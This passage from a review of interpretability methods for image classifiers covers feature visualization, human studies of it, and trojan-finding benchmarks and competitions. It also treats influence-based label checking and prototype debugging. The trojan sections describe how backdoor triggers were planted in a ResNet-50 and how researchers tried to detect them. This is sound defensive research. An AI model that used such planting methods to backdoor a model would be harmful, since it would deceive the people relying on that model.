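| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

By this measure, the prototypes were slightly more typical of their class than real photographs were. For three of the classes, Tagade and Rumbelow also give the correlations for optimal inputs computed with the older method on ResNet-18:

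| Class | *Prototype Generation* | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The older method's correlations are all below 0.41, which is the average for photographs of the wrong class. This supports the original finding on a second network and shows that not all optimal inputs have the problem.

Tagade and Rumbelow had tuned their transformations to raise the same correlation, but only on ResNet-18's "goldfish" image. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the settings also worked on InceptionV1, which makes it less likely that the result is circular.

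Averaging is a more serious limitation. Suppose one photograph of a class gives two units activations of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. The average is 2 and 2. An input with those activations would match the average exactly, although neither photograph activates both units moderately. A prototype can therefore be closer to the average than any photograph is, yet produce activations unlike those of a real image.

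The results also varied by layer. Prototypes met Tagade and Rumbelow's criterion for rank correlation in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1. Because rank correlation ignores the size of activations, they also measured the distance between activations. Prototypes were closer to the class average than photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1.

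*Prototype Generation* gives a good but incomplete answer to the measurement, and it doesn't answer the theorem. Keeping the search near real data would distinguish f from g, but P and Q have the same highest point within the real data, so a more natural prototype wouldn't tell them apart.

Tagade and Rumbelow respond to the theorem by pointing out that ordinary testing has a similar weakness, since two networks can perform identically on a test set and differ on some future input. They sensibly conclude that prototypes should complement such tests. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because accuracy on thousands of randomly chosen photographs gives a good estimate of accuracy on similar photographs, while a single input chosen for its extreme activation doesn't.

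They correctly predicted that faces would make ResNet-18 confuse mortarboards with academic gowns. This is better evidence that prototypes can be useful, because it concerns the network's behavior on real photographs. They acknowledge that they don't address deliberately altered networks and have no formal proof that their prototypes will be informative in general.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

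An optimal input may help people make good guesses about how a network treats real data, even if it guarantees nothing. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

Each participant saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated a given channel more. Both came from a large collection, one from the photographs that activated the channel most and the other from those that activated it least. Participants also saw reference images for the channel beside the two photographs, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either natural photographs or synthetic images computed with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

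In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic references and 92 percent with natural ones. Without references, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With natural references, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on correct trials.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references:

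| References shown | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One image with a high activation | 64% | 73% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activations | 72% | 91% |

The extra references helped more with natural images than with synthetic ones. Under the same presentation as in the first experiment, the result for synthetic images was ten points lower, while the result for natural images hardly changed. It is therefore uncertain exactly how much synthetic images help, but natural images did better in every version.

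People familiar with neural networks did no better than beginners. Participants did about as well on channels picked at random as on channels the researchers chose because they looked easy to interpret. The second result is reassuring because publications usually show the clearest optimal inputs, and readers might suspect that the rest are much less informative.

One could object that natural references have an unfair advantage because participants also judged natural photographs. A participant could succeed by noticing that a photograph looks like the references, without working out what the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks treat natural inputs. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't test whether synthetic images show how a network might respond to inputs that never appear in the data.

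The researchers also made the task easy on purpose. They used photographs with extreme activations because they wanted to see the best performance that the images could support. For the earlier channel that responds to photographs of a dog with a tennis ball, if the choice were between a photograph of a building and one of another dog with a ball, a participant could answer correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the ball.

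### Do people learn what causes the activation?

According to Olah and colleagues, synthetic images should be good at separating the dog from the ball. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people benefit from this.

The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so they needed some idea of which part of the photograph activated the unit.

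Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, took part. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference image: synthetic images, natural images, a mixture of the two, or natural photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The fifth group saw no references.

| Method of choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People with synthetic references | 67–68% |
| People with natural, mixed or blurred references | 66–67% |
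| People without references | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object most visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the less varied area | 63% |

Reference images of any kind helped a little. With synthetic images, people made about a fifth fewer errors than without references. But synthetic images had no significant advantage over natural ones, and two rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as people with references.

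Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The researchers had also repeated the earlier comparison online and found the same advantage for natural images, so moving the test online doesn't explain why that advantage disappeared here.

People's performance varied far more between units than between kinds of reference. They could easily see what mattered for a unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but for most units they did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more.

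The experiment doesn't entirely rule out the advantage that Olah and colleagues described. A large square may cover both the true cause and whatever accompanies it, in which case understanding the unit precisely would help little. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size limits the precision of their test. A small difference could also fall within the margin of error, which was about 4 points for synthetic images. Still, the experiment directly tested the main argument for synthetic images and found no sign of the expected benefit.

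### Larger networks and newer methods

These experiments used Inception-V1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to understand, since they have more units and each one could represent a single feature. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, ranging from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

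The study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units. With natural references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, scored slightly lower than Inception-V1.

Natural references again beat synthetic ones for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. They left out vision transformers, for which they found no generally accepted way to compute synthetic images.

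Synthetic images tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks. Those networks may be harder to interpret, but the visualization method may also suit them less well, because researchers developed it mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by adjusting the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't revisit every other choice in the method.

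Synthetic images were significantly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This makes sense, because such a network should respond less to the tiny changes that fill optimal inputs with noise. Even for this network, natural images were far more useful than synthetic ones.

The scores of about 80 percent may also give too favorable an impression. When the researchers made the task harder, scores fell sharply. People can evidently recognize what a unit responds to most strongly without learning much about its ordinary responses.

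Newer methods produce images that look much clearer than the ones in these experiments. VITAL (Görgün and colleagues, 2025) optimizes images to match the activations of real reference photographs. They report that people in their user studies found these images more understandable than those of earlier methods. Raters also preferred the diffusion-model images of Zhou and colleagues.

These results are encouraging, but an image can be easy to understand and still mislead, like the realistic cow for a unit that detects grass. VITAL should also do well on a check that compares activations, because its search already matches them. A more demanding test is whether an image helps people predict activations better than natural photographs do. This comparison matters particularly for VITAL's images of hidden units, because VITAL builds them from the patches of training photographs that activate the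 unit most, and a viewer could look at those patches instead.

### Why people do better than the theorem guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues explain how people who saw synthetic references chose correctly 82 percent of the time even though optimal inputs guarantee so little. A person's way of interpreting the images can happen to suit a particular unit, even if it would fail for another unit with the same optimal input.

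The results limit how common some kinds of misleading unit can be. The unit g would reliably fool people in the two-photograph task, because the photograph that looks more like its optimal input activates it less. If every such unit misled people every time, at most 18 percent of the trials in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment could have involved one.

Units like P and Q are harder to rule out. They behave identically at x = 0 and x = 1, so a person who compares only the extremes will be right about both. They differ between those values, and people performed worse when the photographs in the task produced less extreme activations.

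The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for 84 units of Inception-V1. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured how much the direction of the gradient changed between steps. A nearly constant direction means the unit is close to linear in that region.

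Units whose gradients changed direction less during the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the amount of change and people's scores. But the correlation was weaker across all 512 steps, and another measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had no relation to people's scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, then testing whether people find their units easier to interpret.

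## Do optimal inputs help people find faults?

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) computed optimal images for the classes of an image classifier. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network's training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The dumbbell case is a good argument for optimal inputs, because nobody had to suspect beforehand that the network associated arms with dumbbells, or collect photographs of dumbbells without arms. The prior only made neighboring pixels similar, which doesn't favor arms, so the arms must have come from the network.

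However, the images don't show how much the arms matter. The optimal input for the invented classifier with the score 3a + b also contains some arm, yet its highest-scoring training photograph, at (2, 0), contains none. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe no test on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, which would have shown whether the real network had trouble with them. We also can't tell from one example how many faults the images failed to reveal.

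### Debugging a speech classifier

Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues tried the method on sound in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019). Their classifier recognized 35 short spoken words, such as "left" and "off", with 82.75 percent accuracy, and they wanted to know why it made errors.

The optimal inputs came from two kinds of search. One directly adjusted the strength of each frequency band over time, and the other adjusted the code fed into a decoder that had learned to reconstruct real recordings. A speech synthesizer then turned the results into audio, and listeners rated its clarity from 1 ("completely unclear speech") to 5.

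| Result | Direct search | Search through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier recognized the intended word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| A second classifier, trained the same way, recognized it | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with an average clarity rating above 1.5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |

The direct search mostly produced noise. The decoder helped a lot, but a rating of 1.5 is still closer to unintelligible than to clear. The synthesizer caused only some of the loss in clarity, since real recordings passed through it scored about 4.

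To investigate the errors, Soomro and colleagues started from real recordings, raised the output for the correct word, and plotted how the codes moved. The codes for recordings of the same word moved in the same direction, whoever the speaker was. The researchers took this as a strong sign that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The search pushes every recording towards its correct word, so we would expect them to move by word whatever caused the errors. Comparing error rates between speakers would have been a more direct test. The listeners judged only clarity, and nobody asked them to identify a fault. The study shows that activation maximization can produce speech-like sounds, but not that the method helps with debugging.

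### Planting faults in a network

With a natural fault, nobody has an answer key. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four of each kind:

| Kind | What triggers the wrong output | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
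| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the scene | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers planted the trojans by training the finished network for two more passes through the data, with a small share of the images altered or relabeled. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style trojans were designed to work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet an "orangutan" but was not supposed to affect how it labeled other objects.

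Ordinary test photographs don't have smileys pasted into them, so the network can score well on them despite the "bullfrog" trojan, and ranking them by their "bullfrog" logit wouldn't reveal it either. A search that computes its own input could in principle produce a smiley from the network alone. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find a fault without data that contain its trigger. The natural-feature trojans are a less strict test, because some ordinary photographs contain forks.

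Casper and colleagues compared nine methods:

- **Four kinds of feature visualization.** Two maximized the output unit of the trojan's target class, and two maximized the ten neurons in the last hidden layer that raised that output most. For each target, one version worked in frequency space and the other used a small network to generate the image.
- **TABOR,** a tool designed to reconstruct trojan triggers.
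- **Three searches for a patch** that makes the network assign the target class to whatever photograph contains it. One adjusted the patch's pixels, and two used an image generator.
- **SNAFUE,** which computes such patches and then looks for real images with similar representations.

Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Participants saw these ten and chose which of eight features the images most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in color or meaning. Each of the nine methods had its own survey, and a tenth survey showed the images from all nine. A different group of 100 people took each survey.

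### What the participants recognized

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best results came from the two patch searches that used a generator, from SNAFUE, and from visualizing the output unit with the small image-generating network. TABOR and both frequency-space visualizations did not convincingly succeed.

Frequency-space visualization, a standard method, performed poorly. Geirhos and colleagues found that the same method produces unnatural activations. But another visualization of the same output unit was among the better methods, so the choice of output unit can't fully explain the poor result. The two versions represent the image differently, which affects what the search is likely to find.

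Visualizing the output unit worked better than visualizing hidden neurons. Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. A network usually represents a trigger through a combination of neurons, so a single neuron may not show it clearly. The ten chosen neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger, which distract the viewer.

No method revealed the style trojans. Elephant skin has no outline and no fixed place in the image, and a patch search can show only a small piece of it. TABOR normally looks for a small trigger too, but it still failed when the researchers let it change the whole image.

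Participants did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods because each has a different prior and it is hard to predict which will work on a given trojan. They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, but people did better and more consistently.

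In a separate test, the researchers gave an easier task to 16 heat-map methods, which explain given photographs. The photographs already contained a trigger patch, and the researchers measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Only one method, which covers parts of the photograph in turn, consistently beat a simple edge detector. The scores of the two tests aren't directly comparable, since one measures overlap and the other measures people's answers. Still, optimal inputs gave people some useful information without any photograph of the trigger.

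### Four secret triggers

The same trojaned network contained four more trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition to find these triggers and to beat the best earlier survey score, 49 percent.

Yun and her colleagues set a new record in the survey with an improved version of one of the generator-based patch searches. For the secret trojans, contestants knew the target classes and could use any means to guess the triggers. These were their guesses, with the right ones in bold:

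| Method | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | **Spoon** | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | **Spoon** | Basket | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| TextCAVs | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| RFLA-Gen2, Yun's entry | **Wooden spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Flowerpot** |

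The contestants got 15 of their 20 guesses right without a list of options. That is impressive, especially as the triggers worked on only 18 to 40 percent of the photographs that contained them. But the contestants were specialists, unlike the survey participants, who were members of the public.

Some of the wrong guesses suggest why the task is hard. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so these searches may have found what the network normally associates with the class instead of the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, found that when they maximized the logit, strong features learned from ordinary photographs tended to hide the planted one.

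Suppose the "drum" logit is 5 times the amount of drum in the image plus 0.5 times the amount of carrot. With a penalty of half the input's squared length, the optimal input has 5 parts drum and 0.5 parts carrot. The carrot raises the logit, but it makes up so little of the image that a viewer could easily miss it.

Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded differences between the images. They say natural features still dominated many of the results, and that finding trojans reliably would probably take larger sets of images and careful tuning. They doubt the method would be a practical way to find them on a large scale.

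The competition report describes two other ways around the problem. FEUD penalizes resemblance to the target class when it computes a trigger, then uses a text description and a diffusion model to make the trigger clearer. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, the two methods that found all four triggers, compare the trojaned network with a normal one. TextCAVs does this without computing an optimal input. It ranks words by how strongly the concepts they name affect the class's score, then looks for words whose concepts have a larger effect in the trojaned network.

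In the drum example, a normal network's logit would be just 5 times the amount of drum. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 times the amount of carrot, so the optimal input for the difference contains only carrot.

The comparison works because the normal network doesn't have the fault. If two networks learned about dumbbells from the same photographs, both might have the logit 3a + b, and the difference between them would be zero. So the comparison that helped most in the competition could hide the kind of fault that Google's researchers noticed in 2015.

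### Can the images show that a network is unusual?

An auditor may not know which class to examine, or whether the network has a fault at all. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualizations of faulty networks look different from those of normal ones. It used 24 altered versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training.

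Four of their five methods were kinds of heat map. The fifth, called a caricature, is an optimal input based on a given photograph x:

x* = arg max f(x′) · f(x), over all images x′,

where f gives the activations at a chosen layer. The search finds an image that strongly activates whatever the photograph activates at that layer.

A computer judged the results instead of a person. It measured how far a network's visualization was from those of the normal networks, then divided this by the average distance among the normal networks' visualizations to get a score. A method counted as detecting an altered network if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

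| What was different about the network | Networks | Detected by caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to its training images | 3 | 3 |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on photographs with altered textures | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans | 6 | 6 |
| The class number printed on some training images | 4 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 |

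Caricatures detected 17 of the 24, but most of the first ten networks were also noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a simple accuracy test would have exposed them. The result for the six trojaned networks is better, although three of them had triggers in 30 to 50 percent of their training images.

The printed class number is the most like the dumbbell's arm of these, since both appear with a class in the training data without defining it. Caricatures detected only one of the four networks trained with the printed number. Integrated gradients, a heat-map method, detected all four, but only one of the six trojaned networks.

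A second test ruled out the possibility that the caricatures failed because the 50 photographs had no numbers on them. It compared 40 photographs that had the number with 40 that didn't. If caricatures reflected the fault, those made from the numbered photographs should have looked more unusual. Denain and Steinhardt tried seven layers on each of the four networks, and in 25 of the 28 cases chance could explain the result.

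The researchers designed the tests to be easy, so they argue that a failure is more informative than a success. Real networks differ in design and training as well as in their random numbers, which would make an unusual network harder to spot. But a distance between images may miss a small detail that a person would notice, such as a faint digit in one corner. The study also didn't cover optimal inputs for whole classes, such as the dumbbell images, which don't depend on a choice of photograph.

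### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Trojans may be unusually easy to find because networks tend to learn them strongly. Casper and colleagues relabeled about 1 in 1,500 images for each natural-feature trojan. ImageNet has roughly 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so about 800 photographs of forks were labeled "cicada", compared with perhaps 1,200 of real cicadas. Few spurious features that occur naturally would be so consistent and so unrelated to their class.

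In another way, trojans may be harder to find than natural faults. A fork has nothing to do with a cicada, so the two compete for space in an optimal image, whereas the search can easily show a dumbbell together with the arm holding it. The benchmark scores therefore aren't necessarily an upper limit on how well people would find natural faults.

The multiple-choice format is a clearer advantage. If some participants recognize the trigger and the rest guess at random, a score of 49 percent means that only about 42 percent recognized it. The true share may be even lower, because people don't guess at random. If a method produced greenish noise and only one option was green, everyone might choose correctly without learning anything about the trigger. Casper and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with TABOR on some style trojans.

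The researchers had also chosen the right class for the participants to inspect. An auditor of an ordinary ImageNet network would have to check 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images at ten per class. An auditor who noticed a fork in the cicada images would still need to test whether forks change the network's output.

### Faults that nobody planted

SNAFUE includes such a test, which pastes the real images it finds into photographs and records whether the network's classification changes. With ResNet-18, Casper and colleagues found that pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as "carton", and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as "tricycle". They attribute both errors to biases in the training data. Other errors had no such obvious source, such as when pictures of black and white birds caused the network to output "killer whale".

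They ran 5,000 of these searches, each aimed at a class that the network already tended to confuse with the original. In about 19 percent, the best real image succeeded on at least half the photographs it was pasted into. The method did much worse when the classes were unrelated. For pairs of a clothing item and a traffic object, only one of 1,000 images succeeded that often. A pasted cat also differs somewhat from a cat sitting on an envelope, so the errors might be rarer in real scenes.

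In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) used optimal inputs to choose which of a network's hidden units to inspect. They fed each unit's optimal inputs back through the network and recorded the average activation of every unit in the layer. Units with similar lists of activations probably detect similar things, so a unit whose list is unlike most others may detect something irrelevant to the task.

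In ResNet-18, the optimal inputs of one such outlier contained shapes like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for text, but some of its photographs have watermarks. To check the unit, the researchers added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs. In 94 percent of comparisons, a photograph with characters activated the unit more strongly than a photograph without them. The researchers also found similar units in two other networks, including one for Latin text.

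This is better evidence than the dumbbell images, because photographs confirmed what the optimal input suggested. It also shows how much finding a fault depends on the viewer. Most of the outliers in ResNet-18 had no such recognizable pattern, and the researchers found the Latin text unit only after widening their definition of an outlier. They also had some idea of what to look for, because earlier work had already connected Chinese watermarks with the class "carton".

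The units can persist through further training. After Bykov and colleagues retrained one network on chest X-rays, its Latin text unit still distinguished photographs with text from those without in 81 percent of comparisons, down from 84 percent. Since X-ray images can contain printed markings, this is a good reason to check whether text affects the network's diagnoses, though the result doesn't show that it does.

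Another of their examples supports searching without data. One unit in a version of CLIP had an optimal input that suggested *Star Wars*, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most did not, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures. CLIP's own training images are not public, so outsiders cannot search them instead.

More recent examples are rare. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that optimal images for "llama" contained the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. As with the dumbbells, the images alone don't show whether the network would fail to recognize a llama in an open field. Six searches that started from the same noise image gave somewhat different results.

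Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) say in *DEXTER* that activation maximization has made limited progress in recent years, partly because people find the images hard to interpret. Their system searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that the classifier scores highly for a given class. A second model then describes the pictures and writes a report on the classifier's possible biases.

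The system was tested on datasets with known biases, including one in which bird species correlates with a land or water background. In a study, 100 participants were asked how similar the generated pictures were to heat maps of what the classifier attends to. The study did not test whether the pictures helped anyone discover a fault.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to classifiers that expose only their output probabilities, as many commercial systems do. Without gradients, the search relies on a language model to revise the prompt. For example, if a picture scores 0.3 and recent ones averaged 0.2, the language model receives feedback that the prompt is improving but still needs a large change. The search produces a ranked list of words and phrases that gave high scores.

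Searching for high-scoring images with a prompted image generator lets people audit a network without seeing inside it, but the search can only find faults that someone could describe in a short prompt and that the generator can draw. It might reveal that a network relies on elephant skin, but probably not that it relies on a compression artifact. As with other image generators, some details in a picture may also have nothing to do with its high score.

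Other researchers look for spurious features without computing optimal inputs. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) measures how strongly a network's internal features influence one another and how often they appear together. A feature counts as suspicious if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears with it. The method found such features for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer, without anyone inspecting images. But the result depends on the photographs used to count how often features appear together. If nearly every dumbbell in them were in someone's hand, the arm would appear with the class very often, and the method would not flag it.

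## Do training examples and learned prototypes help people find and correct faults?

Training examples and learned prototypes are easier to act on than optimal inputs. A person can correct a label, delete a photograph or forbid a prototype, then retrain the network and test it on new data. An optimal input may suggest that a network associates dumbbells with arms, but it doesn't show what to change.

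### Finding wrong labels

Most datasets contain some wrong labels and are too large for anyone to check every example. A good ranking puts the likely mistakes first.

Koh and Liang rank training examples by self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the network trained without it. A correctly labeled photograph of a dog usually has low self-influence, because the network can learn the label from other photographs of dogs. If the photograph is mislabeled "fish", its self-influence is usually high, because similar photographs are labeled "dog" and the network can learn the wrong label only from this example.

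Ranking by loss is simpler, but it can miss a mistake that the network has learned to fit. The earlier one-weight model predicts θx and learns from the examples (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 5). Suppose the 5 is a labeling mistake and should be 10.

| Training example | Squared error | Estimated rise in error without it | Actual rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
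| (2, 2) | 0.91 | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| (10, 5) | 0.06 | 0.108 | 24.9 |

The mislabeled example has the lowest error because the model has shifted to fit it. Ranking by loss would therefore put it last, but ranking by self-influence puts it first, even though the estimated self-influence is far too low.

Koh and Liang tested the idea on a spam filter with no hidden layers. They reversed 10 percent of the labels on 4,147 training emails, then had a simulated reviewer check emails one by one and correct each reversed label. The reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the dataset when it started with the emails highest in self-influence than when it started with those highest in loss or checked in random order.

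In a later experiment on handwritten digits, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) assigned random labels to 10 percent of the training images, then ranked the images using a measure that influence functions closely match. Checking the top 20 percent of the ranking found more than 80 percent of the mislabeled images, while checking 20 percent at random would find about 20 percent of them.

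Yeh and colleagues used a harder case, a classifier of cars and horses with 40 percent of its training labels reversed and a starting accuracy of only 55 percent. They ranked training examples by the size of their representer weight α. Checking labels in this order found as many wrong ones as influence functions did and gave higher accuracy on test photographs after retraining. Both methods beat random checking.

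With the usual classification loss, though, the representer ranking gives the same order as ranking by the same network's loss, because the loss and the size of α for an example's own label both grow as the network gives that label a lower probability. Koh and Liang had found that ranking by loss did worse than influence functions, so which of these two works better may depend on the data and the share of wrong labels. A fair test should therefore compare against ranking by loss as well as random order, as *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020) does.

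Other papers report further improvements. *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, with 45 percent of labels wrong, its method brought the mistakes to a user's attention sooner than representer points did. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) reports better results than self-influence, but its method needs a small set of correctly labeled examples because it looks for the training examples responsible for errors on that set. Each of the four papers that proposed a method used different data and found its own method best.

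These experiments probably make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers planted the mistakes and a simulated reviewer always knows the right label. When *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the digits with their original labels, many of the top images were ambiguous, badly distorted or similar to a different digit, so a person might not know how to label them.

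Random labeling mistakes are also easier to find than consistent ones. If the people labeling dogs called every malamute a husky, the model could learn each wrong label from the others, so each mislabeled example would have low self-influence.

### Spurious features that nobody suspects

A network can learn a spurious feature even when every label is correct. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such a feature to someone who didn't already suspect it.

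They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the same feature to images the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as faulty if this switched its answer to the chosen class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 percent.

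One of the explanations used influence functions to rank training examples by their influence on a given prediction. To make this more practical, Adebayo and colleagues applied the functions to a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

When an X-ray had the hospital tag, more of the top-ranked training examples for the faulty network also had it. When the X-ray had no tag, a statistical test could not distinguish the rankings for the faulty and normal networks. Someone using this method therefore has to pick an image that contains the spurious feature and notice that the top training examples share it.

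The ranking can even be falsely reassuring, because the fault itself can produce a high score on the same-class test that Hanawa and colleagues used. In the bone-age experiment, every training X-ray with the tag belonged to the class "pre-puberty". If a tagged X-ray from that class brings up other tagged X-rays, they all have the correct class, so the ranking does well on the test.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

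| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw training examples were more cautious than people who saw only predictions, but they were equally cautious about both networks. The other two explanations lowered the faulty network's rating by a point, to the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network.

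The training examples did not visibly help people tell the two networks apart, though a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, and a rating doesn't show whether anyone identified the fault. Earlier studies had reported more success with influence functions, but the researchers in those studies knew about the spurious feature in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on this ability. A good score would mean that the explanations contain useful information, but people might still not notice it. Adebayo and colleagues directly studied whether people do.

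### Marking a prototype as wrong

Part-prototype networks have a fixed list of prototypes, so a person can inspect all of them without first choosing the right test image. If a ProtoPNet has learned to use a hospital tag, the tag should appear among its prototypes.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built a system called ProtoPDebug that lets people correct such a network:

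1. For each prototype, the system shows a person the training images that match it best, with the matching area highlighted.
2. If the area shows something irrelevant, the person marks it. The system cuts out the patch and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all classes.
3. If the prototype is especially good, the system can add the patch to a list of patches to remember.
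4. The network trains further, with a penalty for prototypes that resemble forbidden patches and a reward for those that resemble patches to remember.
5. The process repeats until the person finds nothing irrelevant.

For each class, the penalty is the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any forbidden patch. With ProtoPNet's similarity formula, increasing a prototype's squared distance to the forbidden patch from 0.1 to 10 lowers this penalty from 2.40 to 0.10. The penalty still applies during later training, so the network can't easily learn the same feature again.

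The first test used a planted fault. The researchers added colored squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species, a different color for each, and left the test photographs unchanged. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than one trained on photographs without squares. ProtoPDebug closed this gap after feedback on a single example of each square.

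An older method, IAIA-BL, asks people to mark the relevant pixels in individual photographs. It could not fully close the gap even with every training photograph marked, probably because each set of marks applies to only one photograph, while a forbidden square is ruled out wherever it appears.

The second test used natural backgrounds. The researchers chose five species whose backgrounds affected the network most. In each round, ten new members of the public judged whether a prototype's highlighted patch showed part of the bird or only background. They took about 6 seconds per image and agreed 96 percent of the time.

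The network had learned branches for two of the species and sky for another. After the first correction, it no longer used most of these, but for one species it learned the sea instead. After the second correction, the participants accepted every prototype.

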